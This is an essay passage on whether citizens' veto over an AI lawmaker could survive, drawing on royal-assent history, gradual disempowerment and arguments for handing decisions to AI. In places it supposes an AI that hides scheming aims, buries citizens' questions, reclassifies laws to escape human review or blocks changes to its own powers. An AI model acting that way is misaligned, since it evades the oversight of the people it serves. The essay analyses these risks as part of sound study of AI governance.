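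Comparing the first proposal with the final result can miss some of a veto's influence, because a proposer may improve its drafts in advance to avoid being refused, as writers do when they expect Pettit's editor to object. To detect this influence in the assembly example, researchers could have the AI write practice drafts, telling it that nobody would review some of them and that the assembly would review the others. If independent judges found the unreviewed drafts consistently worse for citizens, that would be evidence that the veto was influencing the AI even in years when nobody used it. The test would fail if the AI guessed that the drafts were only for practice.

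## Vetoes that survive in law but cannot be used

A veto can become a token power without anyone changing the law that grants it. Every bill that passes the British Parliament still needs the monarch's approval, known as royal assent. According to the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders* (2007), the monarch last refused it in 1708, when Queen Anne turned down a bill on the Scottish militia.

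### How royal assent became a formality

Anne's predecessor, William III, had used his veto more freely. He refused five public bills between 1692 and 1696, including one that would have made Parliament meet every year and limited each parliament to three years. In 1694 he accepted a similar bill without the yearly meetings, and by 1701 he had agreed to versions of two of the other bills. Even then, the veto often won him only a delay or a concession.

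Anne refused the militia bill on her ministers' advice. A French fleet was on its way to Scotland to support a rival claimant to the throne, and ministers feared that a Scottish militia would be disloyal. According to an article in The Globalist, she was helping Parliament reverse a decision that everyone wanted to reverse. If so, the last royal veto does not show that Anne could have defied Parliament.

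Later monarchs considered refusing bills but gave way. George IV believed that a bill giving Catholics more political rights would violate his coronation oath, but he assented when his ministers advised him to. In 1914, George V took legal advice about refusing a bill for Irish self-government. He decided not to refuse the bill without convincing evidence that refusal would avert a national disaster or at least calm the country.

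A veto can still work after years without use. Since 1998, a British minister has had the power to stop a bill of the Scottish Parliament from going for royal assent. No minister used it until January 2023, when the Scottish Secretary blocked a bill on gender recognition. The power still worked because the minister had the British government's support.

### Bagehot's queen

The journalist Walter Bagehot wrote in *The English Constitution* (1867) that the Queen had no legislative veto, and would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses unanimously sent it to her. He still saw a purpose for the monarchy. He divided the constitution into dignified parts, which win people's loyalty, and efficient parts, which govern. The Queen headed the dignified part and the prime minister the efficient part. Bagehot thought a government needed both, because it has to gain authority before it can use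 it.

He also described how approval becomes mechanical. George III used to read one class of documents before signing them, until Lord Thurlow told him this was nonsense because he couldn't understand them. Queen Victoria had to sign so many military commissions that some officers received theirs years after leaving the army.

In Bagehot's account, the monarch kept the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn, and a sensible king would want no others. The king could tell a minister that he would not oppose a measure, then explain what was wrong with it and why another would be better. Ministers also had to tell the Queen about every important act while there was still time to reconsider it. A queen who could block nothing might therefore have more effect on a law's content than the 100 citizens in the assembly example, who have a veto but none of these opportunities to influence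 a draft.

This influence depended on advantages the citizens would not have over an AI. A king who had reigned for decades could remember how a similar policy had failed under an earlier government. His rank also made it hard for ministers to ignore him. Even so, Bagehot thought Victoria's husband, Prince Albert, could not rule Lord Palmerston, a prime minister with far more political experience. An AI would have better records than the citizens and no reason to be in awe of them. Their warnings would matter only if its designers had made it take objections seriously.

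Bagehot thought the monarchy was most useful as a disguise that let "our real rulers" change without "heedless people knowing it". He approved of this because he thought most English people were unfit for elective government. We can reject that snobbish judgment and still accept that ceremony can hide a change of rulers. If an assembly kept meeting in the same grand chamber and voting on every law, many people might not notice that power had passed to an AI.

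### Belgium, Luxembourg and Liechtenstein

In 1990, King Baudouin of Belgium, a devout Roman Catholic, refused to sign a bill legalising abortion that parliament had passed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian King Abdicates for Day to Avoid Signing Abortion Law* (1990), the cabinet declared him unable to reign, took over his powers and put the law into force. Brussels Express' *Fun Fact* explains that the cabinet relied on a constitutional article that Belgium had used only once before, when the Germans held King Leopold III during the Second World War. The article was meant for a king who was unable to act, but the cabinet used it to override a refusal.

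Baudouin had agreed to the suspension, which kept his conscience clear without stopping the law. Parliament soon put him back on the throne. The Los Angeles Times' *Belgian King Back on Throne but Future Remains in Doubt* reported that nobody voted against his return, though 93 of the 338 deputies present abstained and some lawmakers wanted to reduce his privileges.

The king was still useful to Belgian politicians. Time magazine reported that the government had fallen eight times in a decade and that Belgians looked to Baudouin for stability. But people who wanted him as king did not necessarily want him to decide whether abortion was legal. Although Prime Minister Wilfried Martens's party had opposed the bill, his cabinet enacted it after Parliament passed it.

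In 2008, Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg said that his conscience would not let him approve a law permitting euthanasia. Prime Minister Jean-Claude Juncker also opposed the law, but he thought Parliament's decision had to prevail. Parliament responded by changing the constitution so that the grand duke would formally announce laws without having to approve them. Henri stayed on the throne but permanently lost his power of assent.

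Liechtenstein's prince can veto a law even if voters have approved it in a referendum. Before a 2011 vote on allowing abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy, Prince Alois, who carries out his father's duties as head of state, said he would veto the change if it passed. Voters rejected it, so he didn't have to. Campaigners then collected enough signatures for a referendum on ending the veto over laws that voters had approved. In July 2012, 76% voted to keep it, with a turnout of 83%.

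Baudouin and Henri each faced a parliament that wanted the law and had a way to enact it without their assent. Alois had most voters on his side. His family had its own fortune, including a large bank, so it did not depend on the state for an income. Before a 2003 referendum on extending the prince's powers, his father, Hans-Adam II, threatened to move to Austria if he lost, and he won with 64% of the vote. The threat was credible because he could afford to leave, and it mattered because many voters associated his family with the country's stability and prosperity.

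The 2012 vote on the prince's powers doesn't show that his veto would survive being used against a large majority. Voters had rejected the abortion proposal themselves, so he had not overruled them. If 60% had approved it and he had vetoed it, the 2012 vote might have gone differently.

### Why others honour a refusal

These cases suggest that a veto remains usable while its holder has support or resources that the other side needs. In an older example from Bagehot, royal jobs and favours were the main way to buy a majority in Parliament, so ministers needed the king's cooperation and had to take his wishes seriously. Once they could get a majority without him, they had much less reason to do so.

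We can apply the same idea to the assembly example. Suppose the people who control the AI would gain G by enforcing a law that the assembly has rejected. Let V be the value of all the work the country depends on, h the share of it that humans do, and s the share of human work that people would withdraw in protest. Overriding the assembly then costs h × s × V, so self-interest gives the controllers a reason to honour the refusal only if:

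h·s·V > G

Suppose the total value of work, V, is 1,000. If the controllers overrode the assembly, they would gain 10, but people would withdraw 5% of their work. If humans do all the work, the controllers would lose 50, so overriding isn't worthwhile. If humans do a tenth of the work, they would lose only 5. The veto becomes unsafe once humans do less than a fifth of the work, even though the country still needs people.

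The veto also fails sooner when more is at stake. If the controllers would gain 40 from a law, overriding the assembly becomes worthwhile once humans do less than 80% of the work. The controllers might still honour rejections of parking charges many years after they stop honouring rejections of laws about who controls the AI.

This calculation treats all work as interchangeable, which can make people look weaker than they are. A few engineers who could shut down the AI's power supply might matter more than thousands of other workers. The calculation also leaves out loyalty and principle, which often make people respect a decision they could profitably ignore.

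### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken human control over much more than lawmaking. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought to function. That need gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, even when nobody is steering.

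States have needed people to pay taxes, fight in armies and staff offices. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. If AI systems produced most of the wealth and did most of the policing and administration, a government could keep governing even if its people stopped cooperating.

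This could happen without any AI system seizing power. A company that used human managers might lose customers to one that let AI make faster decisions, and a country that kept human officials might fall behind its rivals. Each would have a reason to replace people, even if most people disliked the overall result. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it isn't enough for individual AI systems to do what their designers intend.

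One institution might not rescue people from another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could buy food, but they would depend on the government's payments, and the government would no longer depend on taxing their wages. Workers who could once threaten to strike would have little left to withhold, and the government could threaten to stop their income.

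Voting might continue throughout. Kulveit and colleagues expect that politicians could still formally make decisions while relying on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing law. Citizens who approved the results would be close to Bagehot's dignified part of the constitution.

As evidence, they point to states that get most of their income from sources such as oil. These governments depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and the rich loyal. But the pattern has exceptions. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil, and it remained one. Democratic governments also support pensioners and people too disabled to work without taking away their right to vote.

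These exceptions show that established institutions can protect people whose work the state doesn't need, but they are weaker evidence about a state that needs nobody's work. Norway still relied on Norwegian soldiers, nurses and tax officials, and pensioners live among younger people who work and expect to grow old themselves. Kulveit and colleagues describe a situation with no real precedent, so we can't learn from history how long good institutions would last in it.

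In the assembly example, we assumed that officials always carry out the citizens' rejections. Suppose instead that AI systems run the courts, the police and the benefits office. If the assembly rejected a cut in housing benefit and the payments fell anyway, no human clerk could refuse to process the cut. The veto would depend on how the AI was designed, or on the goodwill of whoever controlled it. Pettit would compare relying on that goodwill to living under a kindly master.

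### What else could support a human veto

One reply is that citizens could write their veto into a constitution that is very hard to change. Even if the text could not enforce itself, a clear rule would let everyone see when a government had broken it, which would make it easier for judges, soldiers and voters to act together. The prince of Liechtenstein has a particularly strong form of this protection, because ordinary constitutional amendments need his consent.

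Royal assent is still a legal requirement in Britain, but it does not give the monarch a usable veto. Belgian ministers bypassed their king without breaking the constitution by finding an article they could apply to him. An AI that knew every law and precedent might find such provisions more easily. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that if AI systems draft and interpret most laws, the legal system could become too complex for people to follow. Legal entrenchment is therefore a good safeguard only while people or institutions can understand the rules and have the power to enforce them.

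A second reply is that designers could build AI to respect refusals even when it would gain by ignoring them. No one could design a Victorian cabinet this way. If this worked, the inequality above would no longer describe the AI's behaviour, because the AI would not weigh what it would lose by overriding a refusal against what it would gain. Citizens would also be better off than if they depended on someone's goodwill, provided that independent experts could inspect the design and no single company or minister could change it.

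This reply seems the most promising, but it moves part of the problem to the people who maintain the AI. They would need a reason to keep a feature that sometimes blocked what they wanted, and they might face competition from countries whose AI systems ignored refusals and acted faster. Even if a drafting system respected every rejection, other AI systems could make the important decisions through contracts, prices and administrative rules that never came before the assembly.

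People could also keep control of things that AI needs, such as electricity, computer chips and money. Kulveit and colleagues consider restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, which would help preserve this leverage. The citizens could approve the drafting system's computing budget one year at a time, as Montesquieu's legislature does with public money, and withhold it if officials ignored a rejection.

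The threat would be much weaker if the same computers ran hospitals and water supplies, because the citizens would be cutting off their own services. To make it credible, they would need to be able to stop the drafting system without stopping essential services. Legal ownership may not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the argument that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution even though they started from a strong position.

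All three kinds of protection require sacrifices, which gives people a reason to weaken them. Kulveit and colleagues expect mandatory human oversight and other limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value is lost under such a rule, the more companies and governments gain by avoiding it. They think such rules would need international cooperation to succeed, since otherwise the countries that kept people in control might become the poorest and weakest.

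### Vetoes against elected majorities

The comparison with monarchs fails in one important respect. Baudouin and Henri tried to block laws that elected parliaments had passed. Their failure gave the people's representatives more power, which most democrats would call an improvement. If an AI stopped honouring the assembly's rejections, citizens would lose one of their few ways to influence the law.

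This difference might make a human veto easier to defend. Martens and Juncker disagreed with the laws but accepted that Parliament was entitled to pass them. An AI would have no election to appeal to. Officials who might help a parliament bypass a king could refuse to help an AI bypass the citizens, as long as the AI still needed human officials' help.

Monarchs also had less to fear from losing their vetoes than humanity would. Henri kept his title and the protection of a state that still depended on its people and was accountable to them. If humans lost the power to refuse, they might have no institution left to protect them.

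But the assembly could end up in Baudouin's position. If 90% of the country supported a vaccine law and 51 of the assembly's 100 members rejected it, those members would be blocking a popular majority, as the king did. Officials who bypassed them could say they were acting for the people. The assembly would be more likely to keep its veto if it used that power as most citizens wanted.

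## Adding to the power of refusal, or giving it up

The citizens in the assembly example could try to strengthen their position by adding other powers to their veto, such as the power to amend drafts or dismiss the AI that writes them. They could also give up the veto, which some philosophical arguments support if the AI makes better decisions than they do.

### Authority as a service

One such argument starts from Joseph Raz's theory of authority. Raz thought that people need good options to direct their own lives, but he also thought that obeying someone else can be a sensible use of one's own judgment. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out the three conditions that Raz's theory clearly includes. An authority is legitimate over a person only if:

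- she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by not following them (normal justification);
- in this matter, acting well on those reasons is more important than deciding for herself (independence);
- the authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh those reasons (dependence).

Suppose a hiker in thick fog hires a mountain guide. She wants to reach the hut alive, and she is more likely to do so if she takes the paths he picks. Getting there matters more to her than choosing each turn, and he picks the paths for her safety rather than his own benefit. When he tells her to turn left, she has a reason to turn left and a reason not to act on her hunch that the other path looks easier. His authority does not extend to whom she marries, even if he judges men well, because she has strong reasons to decide that for herself.

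An AI might meet Raz's conditions for legitimate authority over fire-safety rules but not over a town's choice between a concert hall and a swimming pool. Under Raz's theory, citizens would have little reason to keep a veto where the AI met the conditions, since they would do better by following it than by acting on their own view of the draft. Their consent would hardly matter either, because Raz, according to Kirby, treated consent as decisive only when an authority fell just short of the other conditions. Simmons, by contrast, thought nobody has a right to rule people who haven't consented.

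It is less clear whether people must be able to tell that an authority is legitimate. In *The Problem of Authority*, his 2006 revision of the theory, Raz wrote that "to exist authorities must be knowable". People can't reliably act better by obeying an authority if they have no trustworthy way to identify one. But Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work suggest the opposite, and argues that Raz has to choose. Requiring people to reliably believe that an authority meets the conditions makes obeying it compatible with relying on their own judgment. Without that requirement, a government can have authority over people who don't see why it deserves it, which Kirby thinks Raz needs for his view that governments should promote good ways of life.

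The citizens in the assembly example have good reason to want the stricter version. Under it, an AI that wrote excellent laws would have no authority until the citizens could confirm the laws' excellence through an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter.

*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) notes that authority in law always depends on a rule of a particular legal system that confers the power. Even a wise AI would need such a rule before it could be a lawmaker. Someone has to adopt that rule, and the AI's wisdom does not determine who should.

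Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that good results can't fully explain why people should obey democratic decisions. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* similarly concludes that Raz's first condition fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Suppose two towns adopt the same parking rules, one by a vote of its residents and the other on an AI's orders. If the rules are equally good for everyone, it is hard to see what the vote adds on Raz's account, though many democrats think it adds a great deal.

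### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argued in June 2026 that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI. He expects AI systems to become more virtuous than humans, because developers can build them with moral aims in mind, whereas humans evolved through a process without such aims. He also expects them to reason better about hard problems, such as how to divide the resources of space, and to decide fast enough to manage rapid technological change.

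He would not hand over to today's systems. He wants strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. He also wants them to have stable preferences, great skill at philosophy and a willingness to keep revising their moral views. They should first have done well at something less important, such as running a company. Until then, humans would make the big decisions in consultation with AI.

After that point, Adelstein thinks a human veto would do more harm than good. He compares it to letting a rank amateur veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. He also expects people to veto much of an AI's most valuable advice, because they have already corrected the moral mistakes they found easy to give up, and advice about the remaining ones will tend to be unwelcome. For example, he thinks they would ignore a recommendation to take the suffering of wild animals much more seriously.

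The chess comparison works because Carlsen and the amateur both want to win, and the amateur's preferences don't affect which move is best. But whether a rent law is good depends partly on what tenants and landlords care about, and they may know this better than the AI does. The amateur's veto might also help if a gambler had paid Carlsen to lose, but only if Carlsen tried to lose with a blunder the amateur could spot. A human veto is similarly weak protection against an AI that hides its aims well, so even people who want to keep the veto should want Adelstein's tests.

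Those tests are hardest to devise for moral judgment, because nobody has a list of correct answers to check against. Adelstein, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives about a 60% chance that the world could build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He suggests that philosophers could judge the first AIs, which would then judge slightly better ones, and so on. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Mistakes could also build up. If each round of judging had a 90% chance of picking a sounder philosopher, and one failure spoiled the rest, ten rounds would succeed only about 35% of the time.

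Adelstein finds a plan by Carl Shulman more promising. Developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, see which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, and trust those AIs on moral questions. Adelstein admits that this could fail if ethics depends on the right starting intuitions, because an AI could then predict elections perfectly and still be wrong about what people owe to animals. In a discussion published by Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubted that having AIs evaluate their successors would work as well as the argument requires.

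Adelstein also answers the charge that a handoff would disenfranchise people. He expects digital minds, meaning AI systems that can think and feel, to vastly outnumber humans one day, and he thinks a human government might ignore their interests. One form of handoff would be to give them political rights. He adds that people don't seem entitled to a say on everything that affects others, since nobody thinks voters who know nothing about cancer should choose which treatments to develop. Humans could still keep the solar system and leave the rest of the universe to the AIs.

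Giving digital minds the vote could concentrate power. A company could outvote a country of 50 million adults by running 51 million copies of one system, and anyone who could alter the copies' values would then control the country's elections. To prevent power grabs, Adelstein suggests requiring leading models from different companies to agree on a plan, while human and AI investigators look for collusion. This safeguard is sensible, but models trained on much the same text might make the same mistake.

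If a handoff happened early, he would want a legal process, like a constitutional convention, for humans to take back control. The Forethought discussion also considers whether humans should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't give in to the Sirens. The case for doing so is presumably that people would be most tempted to take back control when the AI told them an unwelcome truth.

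Adelstein points out that human control can also be hard to undo, because people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. That is true, but people who keep control can still hand it over later. Once they have handed it over, they can take it back only if the AI honours the process for doing so and enough people can still write a budget or run a ministry without help. If nobody had done that work for 30 years, the legal right to resume control might be useless. To keep that right usable, people would have to practise governing while the AI did it better.

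Under a reversible handoff, people could not stop individual laws, but they could end the whole arrangement. The assembly's members can veto any law but can't end the AI's monopoly. Popper, who wanted citizens to be able to dismiss their rulers, would have good reason to prefer the reversible handoff.

### Trusting an AI and letting it decide

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes scenarios of AI development, distinguished in March 2026 between handing over trust and handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm and rely on the systems not to. They hand over decisions when the systems decide on their own, or when a human formally approves but in practice does whatever the AI recommends.

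Trusting someone is different from letting them make the decisions, and either can happen without the other. A charity's trustees might find a chief executive who would never lie to them and would resign if they asked, but who would take risks with the charity's money that they would hate. They could trust her without wanting her to decide everything. A woman who designs every feature of a program but lets an AI write the code still makes the decisions, but she is trusting the AI if she could not detect a flaw it had hidden.

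The assembly's citizens have handed over most decisions about new laws. As long as human officials carry out their rejections, the citizens have some protection if the AI turns against them. If AI systems also ran the police and the courts, the citizens would have handed over trust as well. Kokotajlo expects the people in charge of AI programmes to hand over trust too early, while the systems are still dangerous, and to hand over decisions too late, once human approval mostly causes delay.

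It is hard to say when someone has handed over a decision, because advice can shape much of the choice. Suppose a president makes every decision herself, but an AI writes all her briefings. The AI tells her which problems are urgent, which three responses are realistic and what each would cost. She still has the formal right to decide, but she has handed over much of the deciding. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a system can have more practical influence than its formal authority suggests, because it can also act through the person who holds the right to decide.

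Presidents have always depended on advisers, but a president can ask a human adviser to explain himself and can usually follow the answer. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, worried that algorithms would take this ability away. He used "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. He separated two complaints about such systems: that they collect people's data secretly, and that they may work in ways human reason can't follow. He thought the second was at least as serious and more neglected.

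Danaher built on the philosopher David Estlund's argument about rule by the knowledgeable. If we judge political decisions by their results, and some people know better than others how to get good results, it seems those people should rule. Danaher noted that algorithms could replace those people in the argument. He thought that results and fair procedure both mattered, because judging by results alone could justify torturing a witness to get accurate evidence, and a fair procedure wasn't enough if it clearly led to bad decisions. So he allowed that an algocracy might produce better decisions and still lose legitimacy because people could neither understand the decisions nor take part in making them.

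A veto doesn't answer this worry. Danaher borrowed a classification from the debate about military drones and illustrated it with a tax authority. With a human "in the loop", the algorithm picks people to audit only when an official asks it to. With a human "on the loop", it issues recommendations constantly, and officials choose whether to follow them. With humans "out of the loop", it does everything. The assembly is roughly on the loop. Danaher warned that people in or on the loop may be unable to second-guess a system whose reasons are too complex to put into words. He was pessimistic about solutions because he thought that resisting such systems would sacrifice real benefits and that people would struggle to keep up with the systems.

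Volkov (2025) replied in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that being impossible to understand makes a government illegitimate only when it leads the government to violate its duties to the public or the public's rights. Volkov added that algorithms don't seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant way. That may be right, but the people who choose to install an algorithm do have duties. If a city cuts off someone's housing benefit, it owes her a reason she can dispute, whether a clerk or a computer made the decision.

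### Adding one power at a time

People who share Danaher's worry could give the assembly more than a veto. The smallest addition would be a right to return a draft with reasons and get an answer. If members rejected a rent law for opposite reasons, as in the earlier example, the AI would learn this and might try separate rules for small and large landlords. This answers the objection that a refusal conveys very little, but it would add a delay of perhaps 30 days each time. If the AI could answer and send back the same text, the members would gain only an explanation.

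Letting the human choose among rival drafts would weaken the proposer's control over the result. In the earlier bargaining example, the old rent law was at 2 on a scale of strictness, the human wanted 5, and an AI that wanted 9 could get 8. If a second AI wants 1 and the human can choose whichever draft she prefers, each AI can win only by coming closer to 5 than its rival, so competition pushes both drafts towards 5. If the second AI wants 7 instead, it can propose 7 and win, because the first would have to go below 7 to beat it and would rather lose. If both want 9, they have no reason to compete, and the human may still end up with 8. Rival drafts therefore help most when the drafters have opposed aims. They also give members more to read, and with three or more drafts, majorities can cycle, as they did over the budget surplus.

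A power to amend would let the assembly write an exemption for new buildings into the rent law itself. The citizens would no longer depend on the AI to think of the compromise that most members want, and by Montesquieu's definition they would be making law. The main drawback is lower-quality laws. In a law with ten clauses, each clause may affect the other nine, and members who rewrite one can easily break another. The AI could report such conflicts before the final vote, which would take a little time and prevent many mistakes.

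The power to amend still doesn't help members on subjects where the AI sends no draft. Suppose the AI wants a rent law at 1, the old law is at 2, and the members would amend a draft to 5. The AI sends nothing, because it prefers 2 to 5.

Repeal would let the citizens learn from experience. Suppose a new bus scheme is equally likely to bring 10 units of benefit or 12 units of harm a year. Citizens who can never undo it should refuse it, because they would lose 1 unit a year on average. If they can repeal a failed scheme after one year, they expect to lose 1 unit in the first year and gain an average of 5 in each later year, for a net gain of 44 over ten years. Repeal also answers the objection that silence for 30 days binds people forever, and it lets citizens reverse a series of small steps after they notice where it is leading.

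Repeal harms people who relied on the law, such as a company that bought buses because of it. It also can't undo the flooding of a valley, and it may restore an old rule that no longer suits anyone. A minimum trial period would reduce the disruption, though people would have to live with a bad law until the period ended.

Setting aims would change the citizens' role more than any of these. They might tell the AI that rents should not force existing tenants to move, that it should be worthwhile to build new homes, and that the first aim takes priority if the two conflict. Pettit's drinker controlled his friend's interference in this way, by giving instructions in advance. Setting aims needn't slow the AI down much, because the assembly could do it once a year and let the AI draft as quickly as it could. If the AI fell short, the members could point to an aim it had missed instead of just saying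 they disliked the result.

However, an assembly that sets a general aim leaves many choices to the AI, and some will matter more than the aim. An interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking gives the example of someone telling an AI to invent a fusion reactor. If the AI had to wait hours or days to learn whether the reactor should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, it would probably decide for itself. The assembly could list in advance the choices that the AI must refer back to it, such as any that would force more than 1,000 people to move. But nobody can list every important choice, and each one on the list adds delay.

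A power to put questions on the agenda would help workers whose employers can fire them for their political views, since the AI could no longer protect the old law by drafting nothing. Combined with amendment and a final vote, it would also let citizens guarantee a law of their choosing, whereas a veto guarantees only the default. But the assembly might receive too many questions. If one adult in 10,000 raised a question each year in a country of 50 million adults, it would receive 5,000 a year, or 20 every working day. The assembly could require signatures, as Condorcet proposed. It could also ask the AI to group similar questions, but then the AI might bury a request for a ban on political firings inside a general review of employment law.

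Citizens would have more influence if they could replace the AI that drafts their laws. Popper and Schumpeter showed why the power to dismiss matters, and this power answers the republican objection that the AI faces no consequences from the public. Maintaining it would be expensive, because a replacement has to be ready before anyone needs it. A new system might also write worse laws while it learned the country's needs. Replacing the AI would change little if one developer had built every candidate and given them all the same aims.

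Finally, the citizens could reserve some decisions for humans and let the AI only advise on them. The rule that gives the AI its role is an obvious candidate, since otherwise the AI could block any change to its own powers. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* gives a reason to reserve others. She argues that when judges, doctors or citizens leave high-stakes decisions to AI, they risk degrading their own dignity and that of the people affected, even if the AI always reaches the conclusion a human expert would. She also argues that a person facing prison is owed a decision by someone who takes responsibility for it, and that handing over this responsibility weakens people's sense that they are responsible for one another.

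Reserving some decisions for humans may mean accepting worse ones. If human judges wrongly convicted two of every 100 people tried and an AI wrongly convicted one, reserving trials for humans would send one more innocent person to prison for every 100 tried. Some defendants might gladly give up the dignity of a human verdict. Susienka's argument is more persuasive where humans and the AI do about equally well, or where people disagree about what a good decision would be. Someone must also decide which matters are reserved for humans. If the AI decides, it could classify a law on prison sentences as a budget measure and so remove it from the reserved area.

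### Approval that requires understanding

Some proposals would leave people with a veto but make them use it more thoughtfully. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, considers a future in which AI runs companies and perhaps armies and governments, because it works faster than people and is easier to manage. The talk proposes what it calls a leash, which means developers would build AI systems to seek human approval before any consequential action, such as firing someone or making a large payment. The person approving the action would have to understand the reasons for it and its benefits and drawbacks, rather than simply click "okay", so the AI might need to teach her the background and even quiz her.

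The leash would meet Simmons's demand that people know what they are consenting to, and it would ease Danaher's worry about decisions nobody understands. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says reviewers need information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse, and the leash would supply some of these. But an AI that writes both the lesson and the quiz can teach someone to repeat its case. A pass would mean more if an independent critic set half the questions.

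If each lesson and quiz took 20 minutes, the assembly's 100 members could cover only a quarter as many decisions as in the earlier five-minute reviews, or about 0.24% of the million the AI makes each day. The talk acknowledges that there would be strong pressure to remove the leash because it slows things down. It treats over-regulation as a worse problem, since governments might come under pressure to keep AI out of jobs it could do well. Its example is the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

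Developers could start now with simple cases, such as an AI assistant that asks its owner before spending her money or giving her password to another website. She is well placed to judge these requests because she set the task herself. But the manager of an AI-run company might pass every quiz about a plan to close a factory and still have had no part in deciding the company's aims. For her to have a part, the owners would have to let her set those aims before the AI starts planning.
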